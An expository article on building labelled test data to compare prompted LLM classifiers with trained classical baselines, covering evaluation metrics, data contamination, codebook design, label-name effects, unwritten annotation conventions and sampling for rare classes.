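# Ground truth and test data for comparing LLM classifiers with classical baselines

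## What is compared, and what the labelled data must do

Text classification means assigning a text to one class from a fixed list, as spam filters and programs that route customer emails or sort news by topic do. For decades the usual method was to collect texts, pay people to label them and fit a statistical model to the labels. In a newer method, which needs no fitting, a developer describes the classes in ordinary words to a large language model (LLM), a model trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, and uses the LLM's answer as the label. Someone choosing between the two methods will want to run both on correctly labelled texts and count the mistakes. The count is only as reliable as those texts and labels, and flaws in them rarely affect both systems equally.

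In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) built test data for deciding whether a message contains a threat. Genuine threats are scarce, so they pooled 606 from a hate-speech collection with 309 from a corpus of threatening English, 915 in all. They then added 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless texts, either from the same hate-speech collection or from a different one, which gave six datasets.

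### How the systems classify

The simplest classifiers treat a message as a bag of words: they keep the count of each word and drop the order. Naive Bayes, to which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a chapter, starts from how often each word occurs in the labelled threats and in the labelled harmless texts. For a new message it computes

P(threat | message) ∝ P(threat) × P(word₁ | threat) × P(word₂ | threat) × …

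and the same product for the harmless class. The larger product wins. Suppose "hurt" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in the threats and 4 of every 10,000 in the harmless texts. Each "hurt" then multiplies the odds of a threat by five. With 915 threats against 5,000 harmless texts the odds start at about 1 to 5.5, so a single "hurt" brings them close to even and the other words decide.

Logistic regression and support vector machines can work from the same counts, but they fit the weights of all words jointly, so two words that always occur together do not count double. Many of these classifiers use TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are frequent in the message and rare in the collection. Unless the builder adds word pairs as features, these classifiers ignore word order and give "I will hurt you" and "Will I hurt you?" the same score.

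An encoder is a smaller language model of the BERT type. Its developers first train it on unlabelled text by hiding some of the words (15% of them, in BERT's case) and making it predict them from the words on both sides. The builder of the threat filter then adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the network by passing labelled messages through it repeatedly. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the labelled class more probable. A fine-tuned encoder can tell the two sentences above apart. As Huynh and Pham (2026) point out in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, it also always returns one of the listed classes. Encoders and bag-of-words models differ greatly, but both are classical baselines, meaning non-LLM classifiers trained on labelled examples of the task.

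An LLM needs no such training. Its user writes a prompt containing an instruction, the class names, perhaps a line defining each, and the message. The LLM generates an answer, and a program searches it for a class name. The method is zero-shot if the prompt gives only instructions and few-shot if it also includes a handful of labelled examples. Neither changes the model's weights. The answer may not match any class. On Reddit posts about mental health, Huynh and Pham got unusable answers for 15.1% of posts from GPT-5.6 Luna and for none from Claude Sonnet 5. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) describes Typed Decision Models, such as Jev, as answering typed questions with a probability for each option. These models avoid the problem of unmatched answers and also need no task training.

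A developer can also fine-tune an LLM on labelled examples, as Nguyen and colleagues did with three LLMs. Papers often report such models simply as "LLMs", but readers can learn little about prompting from these models' results.

### The labelled data and the scores

The labelled texts are split into three sets: a training set for fitting the classical baseline, a validation set for making choices, such as when to stop training or which prompt wording to keep, and a test set for measuring the final choice once. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with zero-shot systems on emotion labels in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*. They stopped training each encoder after five rounds without improvement on the validation set and went back to the best round. If they had used the test set for this, they would have picked rounds that happened to suit those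 texts, and the encoders' scores would have been too high. A developer who tries twenty prompts on the test set and reports the best one inflates the LLM's score in the same way.

Ground truth means the labels that count as correct when systems are scored, though these labels can be wrong. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, relabelled 231 messages from one person's inbox and found that the message types stored by the owner's email agent were right 28% of the time. Always choosing the most common type would have scored 57%. The stored types came from keyword rules and an earlier LLM, so using them as ground truth would have favoured whichever system best reproduced their mistakes.

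The scores themselves come from simple counts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a TF-IDF classifier on data with 5,000 harmless texts from the hate-speech collection. Their published figures imply these counts for the 592 test messages:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (93) | 42 | 51 |
| Harmless (499) | 15 | 484 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, 526 of 592, or 88.9%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are threats, 42 of 57, or 73.7%. Recall is the share of threats that the filter flags, 42 of 93, or 45.2%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 56.0% here. F1 is calculated separately for each class. For the harmless class it is 93.6%, and macro-F1, the unweighted average over the classes, is 74.8%.

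Accuracy makes a filter look better than it is when one class is rare. A filter that never flagged anything would score 84.3% on these messages. A word-vector classifier in the same experiment caught only 2 of the 93 threats and still reached 84.6% accuracy, with an F1 of 4.2%. The choice of score can also change which classifier ranks higher. On Lucca's emails, logistic regression on word counts beat the LLM Gemma 4 26B on accuracy for message type, 78.8% to 74.0%, but lost on macro-F1, 47.4% to 54.2%. The regression never predicted the two rarest types, but these had only 5 and 3 examples in the whole collection, and Lucca treats macro-F1 on them as unstable.

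### What went into each system before the test

By the time the systems reach the test set, they have very different histories.

| System | Text used before the task | Labels from the task | Annotators' unwritten habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words classifier | None | The training set | Learnable from the labels |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Large general collections | The training set | Learnable from the labels |
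| LLM, zero-shot or few-shot | Much of the public web, perhaps including the test set | None, or the few in the prompt | Mostly missing unless the prompt states them |
| Fine-tuned LLM | Much of the public web, perhaps including the test set | The training set | Learnable from the labels |

An unwritten annotation convention can favour a trained classifier over a prompted LLM. If the people who labelled the threat data always marked quoted song lyrics as harmless, however violent, a classifier trained on hundreds of such cases will learn the rule. An LLM whose prompt asks only whether the message contains a threat will be marked wrong on many of the lyrics, and its score will look like a failure to recognise threats. Contamination, the presence of test items in an LLM's training data, can favour the LLM instead. If the labelled test messages are on a public web page, the LLM may have seen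 the answers in training, while a bag-of-words model fitted only on the training set could not have. Label errors also favour the trained classifier when they follow a pattern it can learn.

Encoders, too, may already have been trained on the collection that the test data comes from. Piccolo and colleagues found that this was true of one of their two encoders, whose developers had trained it on SemEval-2018, the source of two of the study's ten datasets. The researchers left those two datasets out of every comparison involving that encoder.

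Huynh and Pham measured how unequally a single defect can affect different systems. Their labels recorded which Reddit forum a post came from, and 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum contained the word "anxiety" or a variant. When they deleted the names of the conditions from the posts, fine-tuned BERT's F1 for anxiety fell from 82.4% to 69.4%, which put it behind zero-shot GPT-5.6 Luna, whose F1 fell from 80.6% to 72.0%. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, an LLM they had fine-tuned on the same posts, lost 25.4 points, more than any other system. This suggests that training on the labels made the systems depend on the condition names, but the experiment cannot prove it because the systems also differ in size and design. GPT-5.6 Luna was also tested on a sample of only 5,000 of the 9,167 test posts.

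Something similar happened with the threat data. With 5,000 harmless texts from the hate-speech collection, Nguyen and colleagues got an F1 of 56.0% from TF-IDF, 59.4% from BERT and 83.8% from a fine-tuned LLM, Mistral 7B. With 5,000 harmless texts from the other collection and the same pool of threats, TF-IDF rose to 72.4%, BERT to 67.1% and Mistral to 86.6%. Changing the source of the harmless texts cut Mistral's lead over TF-IDF from 27.8 points to 14.2 and put TF-IDF ahead of BERT. The new harmless texts may have had a vocabulary that revealed where they came from, or they may just have been easier to classify.

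### Three broad comparisons

Large comparisons do not agree on a winner, and much of the disagreement follows the type of task. Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, used four datasets in eight languages each, 32 in all. They gave GPT-4 one English prompt per task, zero-shot, and trained two classical baselines on the full training sets: a fine-tuned multilingual BERT, and a logistic regression whose inputs came from a multilingual encoder instead of word counts. Averaged over the languages, the accuracies (in %) were:

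| Task | Classes | Zero-shot GPT-4 | Logistic regression | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 3 | 66 | 62 | 56 |
| Topics of Bible verses | 6 | 52 | 54 | 64 |
| Voice commands, by scenario | 18 | 63 | 75 | 89 |
| Voice commands, by intent | 60 | 66 | 82 | 85 |

GPT-4 led on sentiment and trailed everywhere else. On the voice commands, it did worse on the 18 scenarios than on the 60 intents, even though the intents are subdivisions of the scenarios and a system that gets the intent right should get the scenario right too. Scenario names that don't make clear where one scenario ends and the next begins would produce this result. But the logistic regression also did worse on scenarios, so the result is at most a hint that the names are unclear.

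Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, found much the same division with stronger LLMs. They compared nine zero-shot LLMs with encoders fine-tuned for each task, on 14 test sets in English and five South Slavic languages. On the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and a distilled DeepSeek model did consistently worse than the encoder. On the genre of web pages and the topic of news articles and speeches, the encoders beat most of the LLMs. Across all test sets, GPT-5 had an average rank of 2.29 among the ten systems, GPT-4o 2.36 and the encoders 3.21.

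*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but its LLMs were open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same labels as the other classifiers. An LLM had the highest macro-F1 on 21 of the 22 topic and sentiment datasets. If the best model of each kind is compared on each dataset, the published scores give the LLMs an average lead of about 11 points over the bag-of-words classifiers and about 3 over smaller pretrained models such as BERT and RoBERTa. (The paper's own summary gives lower averages, about 7% and 2%.) The lead over bag-of-words was 27 points on TREC, a set of short questions, but less than one on 20 Newsgroups, where a support vector machine also beat every smaller pretrained model. The LLMs took on average 590 times as long to train and run as the bag-of-words classifiers.

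The three teams examined their labels to very different degrees. Cunha and colleagues report no checks of the labels or for contamination, although all their LLMs could have been pretrained on these public datasets. Two of the 22 datasets contain film reviews, with exactly 10,662 texts each, and may well be one collection counted twice. Vajjala and Shimangaud used the published labels as they were. They list contamination among their limitations but judge that it is perhaps not a serious concern, because GPT-4 did worse than the trained classifiers on every task except sentiment. That reasoning does not cover sentiment, where GPT-4 won, and contamination could have raised GPT-4's scores on the other tasks even though they stayed below the classifiers' scores.

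Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues report annotator agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement; a common minimum is 0.667. They keep their test sets off the public web, except for the sentiment data, whose labels anyone could download. The LLMs did best on sentiment, which also has the lowest agreement, at 0.53 to 0.66, compared with 0.71 for genre and 0.73 for news topics.

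Contamination, noisy training labels that held the encoder back, or both might therefore account for part of the LLMs' success on sentiment. The LLMs may also actually be better at the task. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification*, conclude from their experiments that BERT-type models do best when surface patterns determine the class, and LLMs when the task requires deeper meaning or knowledge of the world. The South Slavic results do not distinguish between these explanations.

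The encoders' wins also need careful interpretation. For genre, the South Slavic test sets hold only 80 texts per language, and their makers removed difficult cases before and during annotation. For both kinds of topic, an LLM labelled the encoder's training data. For parliamentary topics, that LLM was GPT-4o, which was then compared with the encoder.

LLMs have improved since, and the margins in the most recent work are small. Piccolo and colleagues tested three systems (Jev, OpenAI's decision endpoint and GPT-6 Luna) on ten emotion datasets in five languages. On average, the systems scored about one macro-F1 point below an encoder fine-tuned on the same dataset. The test sets were too small to exclude a true gap of 4 to 5 points, and on individual datasets either the systems or the encoder led by as much as 22 points. Piccolo and colleagues call the systems zero-shot only with respect to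 the study's task and datasets, because nobody outside the companies knows what the training data contained. Deleting the names of the conditions from the Reddit posts that Huynh and Pham used changed the gap between BERT and GPT-5.6 Luna by more than four points, several times the average difference in Piccolo and colleagues' study.

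## Writing label definitions that both systems can use

When an encoder and an LLM score within a point or two of each other, one badly defined label can determine which scores higher. Social scientists put their definitions in a codebook, a document that turns a concept such as "protest" into rules an annotator can apply. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) set out five stages for measuring political concepts with an LLM. The first is to prepare the codebook for both human and LLM readers. The next four are to run basic tests of whether the LLM can work with the codebook, measure its zero-shot accuracy, analyze its errors and, if necessary, fine-tune it.

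In a comparison with a classical baseline, annotators use the codebook to label the training and test sets, and the developer copies it into the LLM's prompt. The baseline doesn't receive the codebook, so it can learn the annotators' rules, including unwritten ones, only from the labels. Some datasets have no written definitions for the developer to copy. For example, RVL-CDIP, a widely used set of scanned documents, came without definitions of its classes.

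### What a definition has to settle

A name and a one-line description are enough for the easy texts. The rest of a codebook entry is for texts on which two sensible readers would disagree. For a filter that sorts messages into threats, abuse and everything else, the entry for threats might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Core rule | The writer announces an intention to hurt someone physically. |
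| Include | Conditional threats ("come here again and I'll break your arm"); threats on someone else's behalf. |
| Exclude | Quoted song lyrics and film lines; reports of threats that other people made; wishes ("I hope you fall down the stairs"). |
| Boundary case | "You'll regret this" counts only if the message also mentions physical harm. |
| Precedence | A message with both a threat and an insult is a threat. |
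| Too little to go on | If the message breaks off before its meaning is clear, mark it "unclear", not "everything else". |

The exclusions in a label definition matter as much as the core rule. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) had LLMs mark disease names in biomedical abstracts and required every new rule to have the form IF, THEN, EXCEPT. Under one rule, the annotator marks each condition in a list, such as anaemia and a rash, except where the word only modifies something that is not a disease, such as a gene. Without the exception, the rule would recover missed diseases but also add false ones. The rule also establishes which label takes precedence, leaving "breast and ovarian cancer" to a separate label for compound names.

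The codebook needs a rule for texts that fit several labels. The Global Terrorism Database, which Meher (2026) used in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, allows several attack types per event, so a bombing followed by a shooting gets both labels. The classifier has to make a separate yes/no decision for each type, and the prompt has to ask for all types that apply. If the codebook allows only one label, it needs an order of precedence. Otherwise, each annotator will choose differently. The baseline will learn the most common choice from the training labels, but the LLM will have to guess it.

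Texts that fit no label are harder, because "none of these" can mean that the text belongs elsewhere or that it contains too little information. A vague catch-all can also skew a model's choices. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) gave models two options, A and B, one defined by a specific rule and the other by "none of the above applies". Swapping the letters changed accuracy, as if the models preferred a letter. When the catch-all was replaced with an explicit negation of the rule, the effect disappeared in two of the models and became small in others. They concluded that the models had favoured whichever option had the more specific definition. A residual class should therefore be defined as concretely as the other classes.

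### From draft to frozen codebook

The person who will use the classifier's output should draft the label definitions, because that person knows which mistakes would do harm. Two or more people then label the same few dozen texts without conferring. Their agreement rate shows how much work the definitions still need, but the texts they disagree on are more useful. Each disagreement comes from either a labeling mistake or a question the definitions leave open.

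Kim and colleagues made the revision a fixed routine, with an LLM in the place of a new annotator:

1. The LLM labels the trial documents using the current guidelines.
2. A program compares the result with the correct labels, groups the errors by the pair of labels involved and picks the largest group.
3. An LLM compares these errors with similar cases that came out right, and describes what separates them.
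4. It turns the description into one general rule with its exceptions and adds the rule to the guidelines, under instructions not to overturn the cases that were already right.
5. The LLM labels the trial documents again. The routine stops when agreement reaches a target set in advance, or when a revision brings no improvement, in which case the researchers discard that revision.

They revised the guidelines on 10 documents and measured the result on 100 others. They report that putting guidelines in the prompt improved the LLMs' annotations and that the routine could improve the guidelines further, though they still see "substantial room for improvement". Rules drawn from only 10 documents may fit those documents better than the rest.

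Kim and colleagues already had correct labels. A new project has none, so the trial can only compare the annotators with each other. Running an LLM on the same texts, with the draft codebook as its prompt, is still useful. Where the annotators agree with each other but the LLM does not, they may share a rule that is missing from the codebook. The annotators should decide what that rule is. If they revise the codebook until the LLM agrees with them, they will have fitted the ground truth to one of the systems being compared.

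The codebook then gets a version number and has to be frozen before anyone labels a test item. The trial texts stay out of the test set because the annotators wrote the rules to fit them. If a later case forces a change, the annotators have to recheck the affected items in both the training and test sets. Otherwise the baseline learns the old rule and is penalized under the new one, while the LLM's developer only has to edit a sentence in the prompt to apply the new one.

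### How often a prompt is enough

In November 2026 Šuppa and Kopčan tested prompts on labels that other researchers had already made. They screened 18,201 papers from four language-processing conferences and chose 24 in which a system assigns labels, scores or rankings. They replaced each system with Jev and compared Jev's score with the published one. They kept each paper's metric and label definitions and, as far as they could, its test items. The resulting benchmark, TDM-Gauntlet, has 46 English test sets. They gave Jev a question based on the paper's prompt or guidelines, but no training examples. They counted a published method as replaced if Jev scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower.

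Jev replaced the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On 8 of these 12, the method had never been trained on the paper's labels. The methods on the other 38 test sets had learned from those labels, so these test sets are the relevant ones for choosing between a prompt and a trained classifier. Jev replaced only 4 of these methods, 2 of which had learned from a small sample of the labels. Across all the test sets, Jev replaced 5 of the 6 methods for yes/no tasks and none of the 5 that choose among more than 300 labels. On the median test set, it reached 86% of the published score.

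Šuppa and Kopčan assigned one main cause to each of the 34 shortfalls. The cause was an annotation convention that the label's name does not reveal in 18 cases, a very large set of labels in 4, and the rounding of Jev's probabilities in 1. The other 11 had a different cause or no clear one. Their leading example is a dataset of posts sorted into six kinds of implicit hate speech. Its annotators applied the label "Incitement to Violence" to posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, whether or not the posts call for violence. The label belongs to 150 of the 900 test posts, and Jev gave it to 85. Jev's macro-F1 was 41.9%, against 60.0% for the published method. The misleading name does not harm a classifier trained on posts labeled this way.

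The figure of 18 is less reliable than it looks. An LLM drafted the causes and one of the two authors checked them, changing 7 of the 34, so nobody judged them independently. Only 5 of the 18 are rated high confidence. In at least one of the 18 test sets, the prompt already included the labelling rule. The task there is to decide in what order two events in a news story happened. Under the guidelines, annotators choose a definite order if they are 80% confident that the writer intended it, and "VAGUE" otherwise. Jev scored 54.4% against 68.6% even with this rule in its question. Šuppa and Kopčan then used 400 labelled examples to adjust Jev's probabilities for each class, without changing the question, and the score rose to 60.0%. The labels probably showed how often the annotators felt less than 80% sure, which the rule does not state.

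They also tested the explanation directly. While optimising Jev's questions, an LLM had written 65 sentences that state a convention. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised the score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4), with probabilities adjusted the same way on both sides. Deleting them from the optimised questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, but this drop was not significant and was not clearly worse than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text. The optimised questions as a whole added 14.4 points.

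So either unstated conventions matter less than the count of 18 suggests, or these sentences stated them badly. An LLM had inferred the sentences from the task and labelled examples, and nobody asked the original annotators which conventions they had followed. The gains were very uneven. Scores rose by more than 9 points on two of the three question sets for a collection of tweets about political and social issues. On the two sets for the hate-speech posts, they changed by −0.8 and +2.5 points, and neither change was significant.

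### What 500 labels add

Šuppa and Kopčan then let each kind of system learn from the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set of 376 to 1,000. They used 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short. They had picked eight for large gaps that they attributed to conventions, and the other five met a fixed rule. They measured what share of the gap between prompt-only Jev and the published method each system closed. On the tweets, for example, prompt-only Jev scored 60.7%, the published method 81.2% and Jev with optimised questions 77.0%, so the optimised questions closed 16.3 of 20.5 points, or 80%.

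| System | Median share of the gap closed | Tasks on which it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|
| Jev with adjusted probabilities | 23% | 0 of 13 |
| Jev with optimised questions | 72% | 3 of 13 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 3 of 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an LLM fine-tuned with LoRA | 97% | 6 of 13 |

LoRA fine-tunes an LLM by training a small number of added weights. For the "optimised questions", an LLM rewrites the question, often as several, and a logistic regression fitted on 400 labelled texts turns Jev's answers into a label. On about half of the tasks, the prompt also shows Jev labelled examples that resemble the text. The result is partly a trained classifier, so it can pick up labelling conventions as other trained classifiers do.

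The table does not show that optimised questions beat encoders, because the encoder's training was unstable on one task and the two were equivalent to within two points over the other twelve. The LoRA figure comes from a single training run per task. Šuppa and Kopčan also developed their search on the eight hand-picked tasks, including the test sets, which could have inflated its results, but it also closed a median of 72% of the gap on the five other tasks.

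The results suggest that the labels carry information missing from the papers' definitions, and that an LLM can learn it too. When fine-tuned on the same labels as the encoder, the LLM did better on 9 of the 13 tasks and significantly worse on none. A classical baseline's advantage over a prompted LLM on such data comes largely from training on the labels.

Šuppa and Kopčan warn that they chose the papers by hand, 15 of the 24 as likely hard cases, so the share of 12 in 46 applies only to their sample. They treated the published scores as exact, had to rebuild some of the test sets and did not test any model for contamination. Three other vendors' decision models also fell short on all 17 of the convention test sets they were run on, so the problem is not unique to Jev. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether its labels were plain enough for a prompt, and had to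 try the task to find out.

### Names, definitions and examples in the prompt

Writing a definition into the prompt does not guarantee that it affects the answer. In a request to a Typed Decision Model, each option has a name and can have a definition; the audit *Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes the definitions as optional. Azizi and colleagues removed or altered each part in turn. On three public tasks, one on sentiment and two on whether one statement follows from another, the small open model Laya scored as follows:

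| What the request contained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class names and definitions | 84.9% |
| Class names only | 85.6% |
| Definitions only, with the options named A, B and so on | 79.7% |
| Neither | 56.9% |
| Each definition under another class's name | 13.6% |

Laya could use the definitions, as the third row shows, but they added nothing when the options also had ordinary names. This does little harm for labels like "positive" and "negative", but it matters when no name could convey the rule. To test such cases, Azizi and colleagues generated support tickets with routing rules such as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back", and put the rule only in the definition. Laya was right on 74.2% of the tickets when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and on 89.3% when they were named A and B. The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary LLM,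 from 78.9% to 90.9%.

Jev has the same weakness to a lesser degree. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,200 yes/no questions and swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no". A system that follows the definitions would choose the same definition as before and return the other name. Jev switched to the other definition on 32.5% of the questions, and Laya on 76.9%. When the names were 0 and 1 instead of "yes" and "no", the figures were 2.1% and 6.5%.

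Neutral names can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues replaced the names with letters on 683 questions with three to sixteen options, Laya's accuracy fell from 56.4% to 27.8%. To check a particular model, a developer can use a test proposed by Azizi and colleagues that needs no labelled data. The developer sends the same request twice, with different names but the same definitions, and sees whether the probabilities change. If they do, the developer can use the validation set to find which names work best. A bag-of-words classifier or an encoder treats the labels as numbered outputs, so renaming them cannot change its score. If "Incitement to Violence" actually covers supremacist posts, giving it an accurate name in the prompt helps the LLM without affecting the baseline.

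Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, ran a similar test with real codebooks for news of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. They moved every definition to a different label. The LLM Mistral-7B chose the label that matched the moved definition on only 3% to 13% of the texts, depending on the collection, and the original label on 21% to 56%. After fine-tuning on the original labels, Mistral-7B and a small Llama model both chose the original label more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They chose the label matching the moved definition more often in only one of six cases, by 2 points. Fine-tuning also raised their ordinary scores, so a high score is weak evidence that a system applies the codebook.

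Swapping definitions is an odd test, because a human annotator who found the definition of "march" under "rally" would suspect a misprint. With the original definitions in place, Mishra and colleagues found that definitions helped where the label names were unclear. On the Pakistani reports, adding the codebook to a prompt that only listed the labels raised Mistral's F1 (averaged over the classes, weighted by size) from 44.9% to 54.8%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B rose from 59.1% to 70.4%. On the protests, where the labels are words like "rally" and "march", both models scored about a point lower with the codebook.

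Examples helped more than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave the models the 20 labelled reports most similar to the one being classified, without the codebook, and F1 on the Pakistani data reached 77.8% for Mistral and 80.5% for Llama. Most of the improvement came from the labels on those examples. When they dropped the LLM and took the most common label among the 20, they kept about nine-tenths of what Mistral had gained from adding examples to the codebook. The method draws on about 21,000 labelled reports, as many as a classical baseline would train on, even though each prompt looks few-shot.

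Apart from Jev, the models in these experiments are small or about two years old. Current LLMs may well follow definitions more closely, but developers should test this before relying on it.

### Is an unwritten rule part of the task?

Meher's results on terrorism show that the gap between LLMs and fine-tuned encoders can depend heavily on the label. Meher gave six LLMs the names of the nine attack types in the Global Terrorism Database, one of which is "Unknown", and asked them to classify 2,000 events. On "Unknown", Claude Haiku 4.5 got an F1 of 3%, Gemini 3 Flash 7% and DeepSeek V3.2 9%. Two encoders, fine-tuned on about 170,000 earlier events, got 61% and 65%. On bombings, Gemini got 95%, level with the encoders.

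About one in nine events in the full test set is labelled "Unknown", and ConfliBERT, the better encoder, found 55% of them. If the sample resembles the full set, this class could account for about 6 of the 14 points by which ConfliBERT beat Gemini on accuracy. Meher argues that a model without labelled examples cannot learn what the coders meant by "Unknown". But the prompt contained no definitions, so the experiment doesn't show how the LLMs would have done if given the database's own rules.

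If some of the coders' practice is unwritten, there is a good case for still counting it as part of the task. A researcher who extends the database needs new events coded like the old ones, or the yearly totals will jump when the method changes. The encoder learned the practice without anyone having to describe it, and a comparison that ignored this saving of work would be unfair to the baseline. Many conventions also exist for a reason. Kim and colleagues describe annotation guidelines as the product of long efforts to turn an application's needs into concrete rules, and some of those needs may be reflected only in the labels.

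Following the coders' use of "Unknown" could mislead someone who wants to know how many of the attacks were shootings. ConfliBERT labelled 1,717 of the 4,328 "Unknown" events as armed assaults, so many of the descriptions apparently read like shootings. If the coders had good reason for doubt, these labels are mistakes. But if the coders were short of time or unusually cautious, an LLM that answers "Armed Assault" may be right and still be marked wrong, while an encoder that reproduces their caution is marked correct. In that case, the coders' habit is an artefact of how the dataset was made, and the encoder's lead would disappear on more careful labels.

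The two positions differ in who will judge the classifier's output once it is in use. One can settle a particular case by describing the suspected rule to that person and asking whether new texts should follow it. If so, the rule goes into the codebook and the prompt. Otherwise, the annotators should relabel the affected texts, including those in the training set, so that the baseline does not learn a rule that will lower its score. Sometimes people want the rule but cannot put it into words. The LLM's developer then needs labelled examples, and the comparison is between two systems that both learn from labels.

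An unwritten rule that the user wants is part of the task, in my view of the evidence above only once both systems have had a fair chance to learn it. Until then the score partly measures how complete the codebook is. Which set-up is right depends on the decision at hand:

| Question | The LLM gets | The baseline gets | Labels that count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we do without a training set? | The codebook | The full training set | New labels made under the codebook |
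| Which system will best continue an existing archive? | The codebook and examples from the archive | The archive's training set | The archive's own labels |
| Which makes better use of 500 labelled texts? | The 500 texts, in prompts or for fine-tuning | The same 500 texts | Labels made in the same way as the 500 |
| Which copes better with a changed rule? | The new codebook | Whatever relabelled texts the budget allows | New labels made under the changed rule |

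The experiments with 500 labels in TDM-Gauntlet answer the third question. TDM-Gauntlet's count of 12 in 46 combines parts of the first two questions, because Jev had only the papers' definitions and was scored against their existing labels. The count is therefore a good estimate of how often a prompt can reproduce someone else's labels, but it probably underestimates how often a prompt can serve a user who writes the codebook and has the test set labelled to match.

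## Choosing the test items and how many are needed

Once a team has frozen its codebook, it chooses the texts that the annotators will label. If the aim is to predict how well a classifier will perform in use, the texts should come from the stream it will classify, such as the messages that reach a threat filter, in the proportions in which they arrive. Choosing texts in other ways can change both the systems' scores and their ranking.

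### Sampling from the stream

The simplest design is a random sample. The developer lists every message that arrived over some period, including any that an existing filter discards, and uses a random number generator to pick which ones to label. Using a single day is risky because it may fall during an election or a service outage. Separating the datasets includes deciding how the period should relate to the dates of the training texts.

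For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples of 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four countries from everything posted on Twitter on 21 September 2022. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. They tested publicly available systems on these samples and on existing academic datasets, and measured average precision, which is a system's precision averaged over all the thresholds at which it could start flagging. The mean fell from 40% on the academic datasets to 9.4% on the random samples. Some of that fall is due to the lower prevalence (the share of items that belong to the class) in the random samples, because a system that ranks tweets at random gets an average precision about equal to the prevalence.

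The ranking of the systems also changed. In French, the zero-shot LLM Aya 23 beat the best open-source trained model on the academic data (37.1% to 35.7%) but lost to it on the random sample (5.3% to 16.0%). In India, the trained model beat Llama 3.1 on the academic data (54.3% to 50.9%) but lost to it on the random sample (7.8% to 13.4%). Both LLMs are small models from 2024. The academic datasets also differ in how they define hate speech, so sampling may not explain the whole reversal.

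### How prevalence changes precision

Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that a system flags) each describe behaviour within one class, so a change in prevalence alone leaves them as they were. Precision mixes the two classes:

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose system A has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, while the more cautious system B has 0.75 and 0.01. For 1,000 messages, the expected results are:

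| | A, balanced test | B, balanced test | A, 2% threats | B, 2% threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats caught | 450 of 500 | 375 of 500 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| False alarms | 25 of 500 | 5 of 500 | 49 of 980 | 10 of 980 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

System A clearly wins on the balanced test but clearly loses at 2% prevalence, although neither system has changed. Someone who reads only the balanced result would also expect one flag in twenty to be false, but in use nearly three in four would be false.

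### Oversampling a rare class and reweighting

At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains about 20 threats, too few to measure recall. The developer can't select more threats directly, because nobody knows which messages are threats until annotators have labelled them. Instead, the developer can divide the stream into strata by a visible feature, such as whether a message matches a word list, and sample some strata more heavily than others. Each labelled message then gets a weight equal to the number of messages in the stream that it represents.

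Suppose 4,000 of a month's 100,000 messages contain a word from a list of violent words. Annotators label 500 of these and 1,500 of the other 96,000, so the weights are 4,000 / 500 = 8 for the first group and 96,000 / 1,500 = 64 for the second. They find 200 threats in the first group and 6 in the second, which implies 200 × 8 + 6 × 64 = 1,984 threats in the month's messages. If a classifier catches 190 of the 200 and 2 of the 6, its raw recall is 192 of 206, or 93%. Its weighted recall is (190 × 8 + 2 × 64) / 1,984, or 83%.

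The weights remove the bias but make the estimate less stable. Catching one more of those six threats would raise the weighted recall by 3 points. A stratum that contains many of the rare items but at a low density therefore needs a large sample, and every stratum must be sampled. When the strata are languages or channels and the only aim is to have enough of each, the developer can sample them in proportion to their size, which makes the weights equal.

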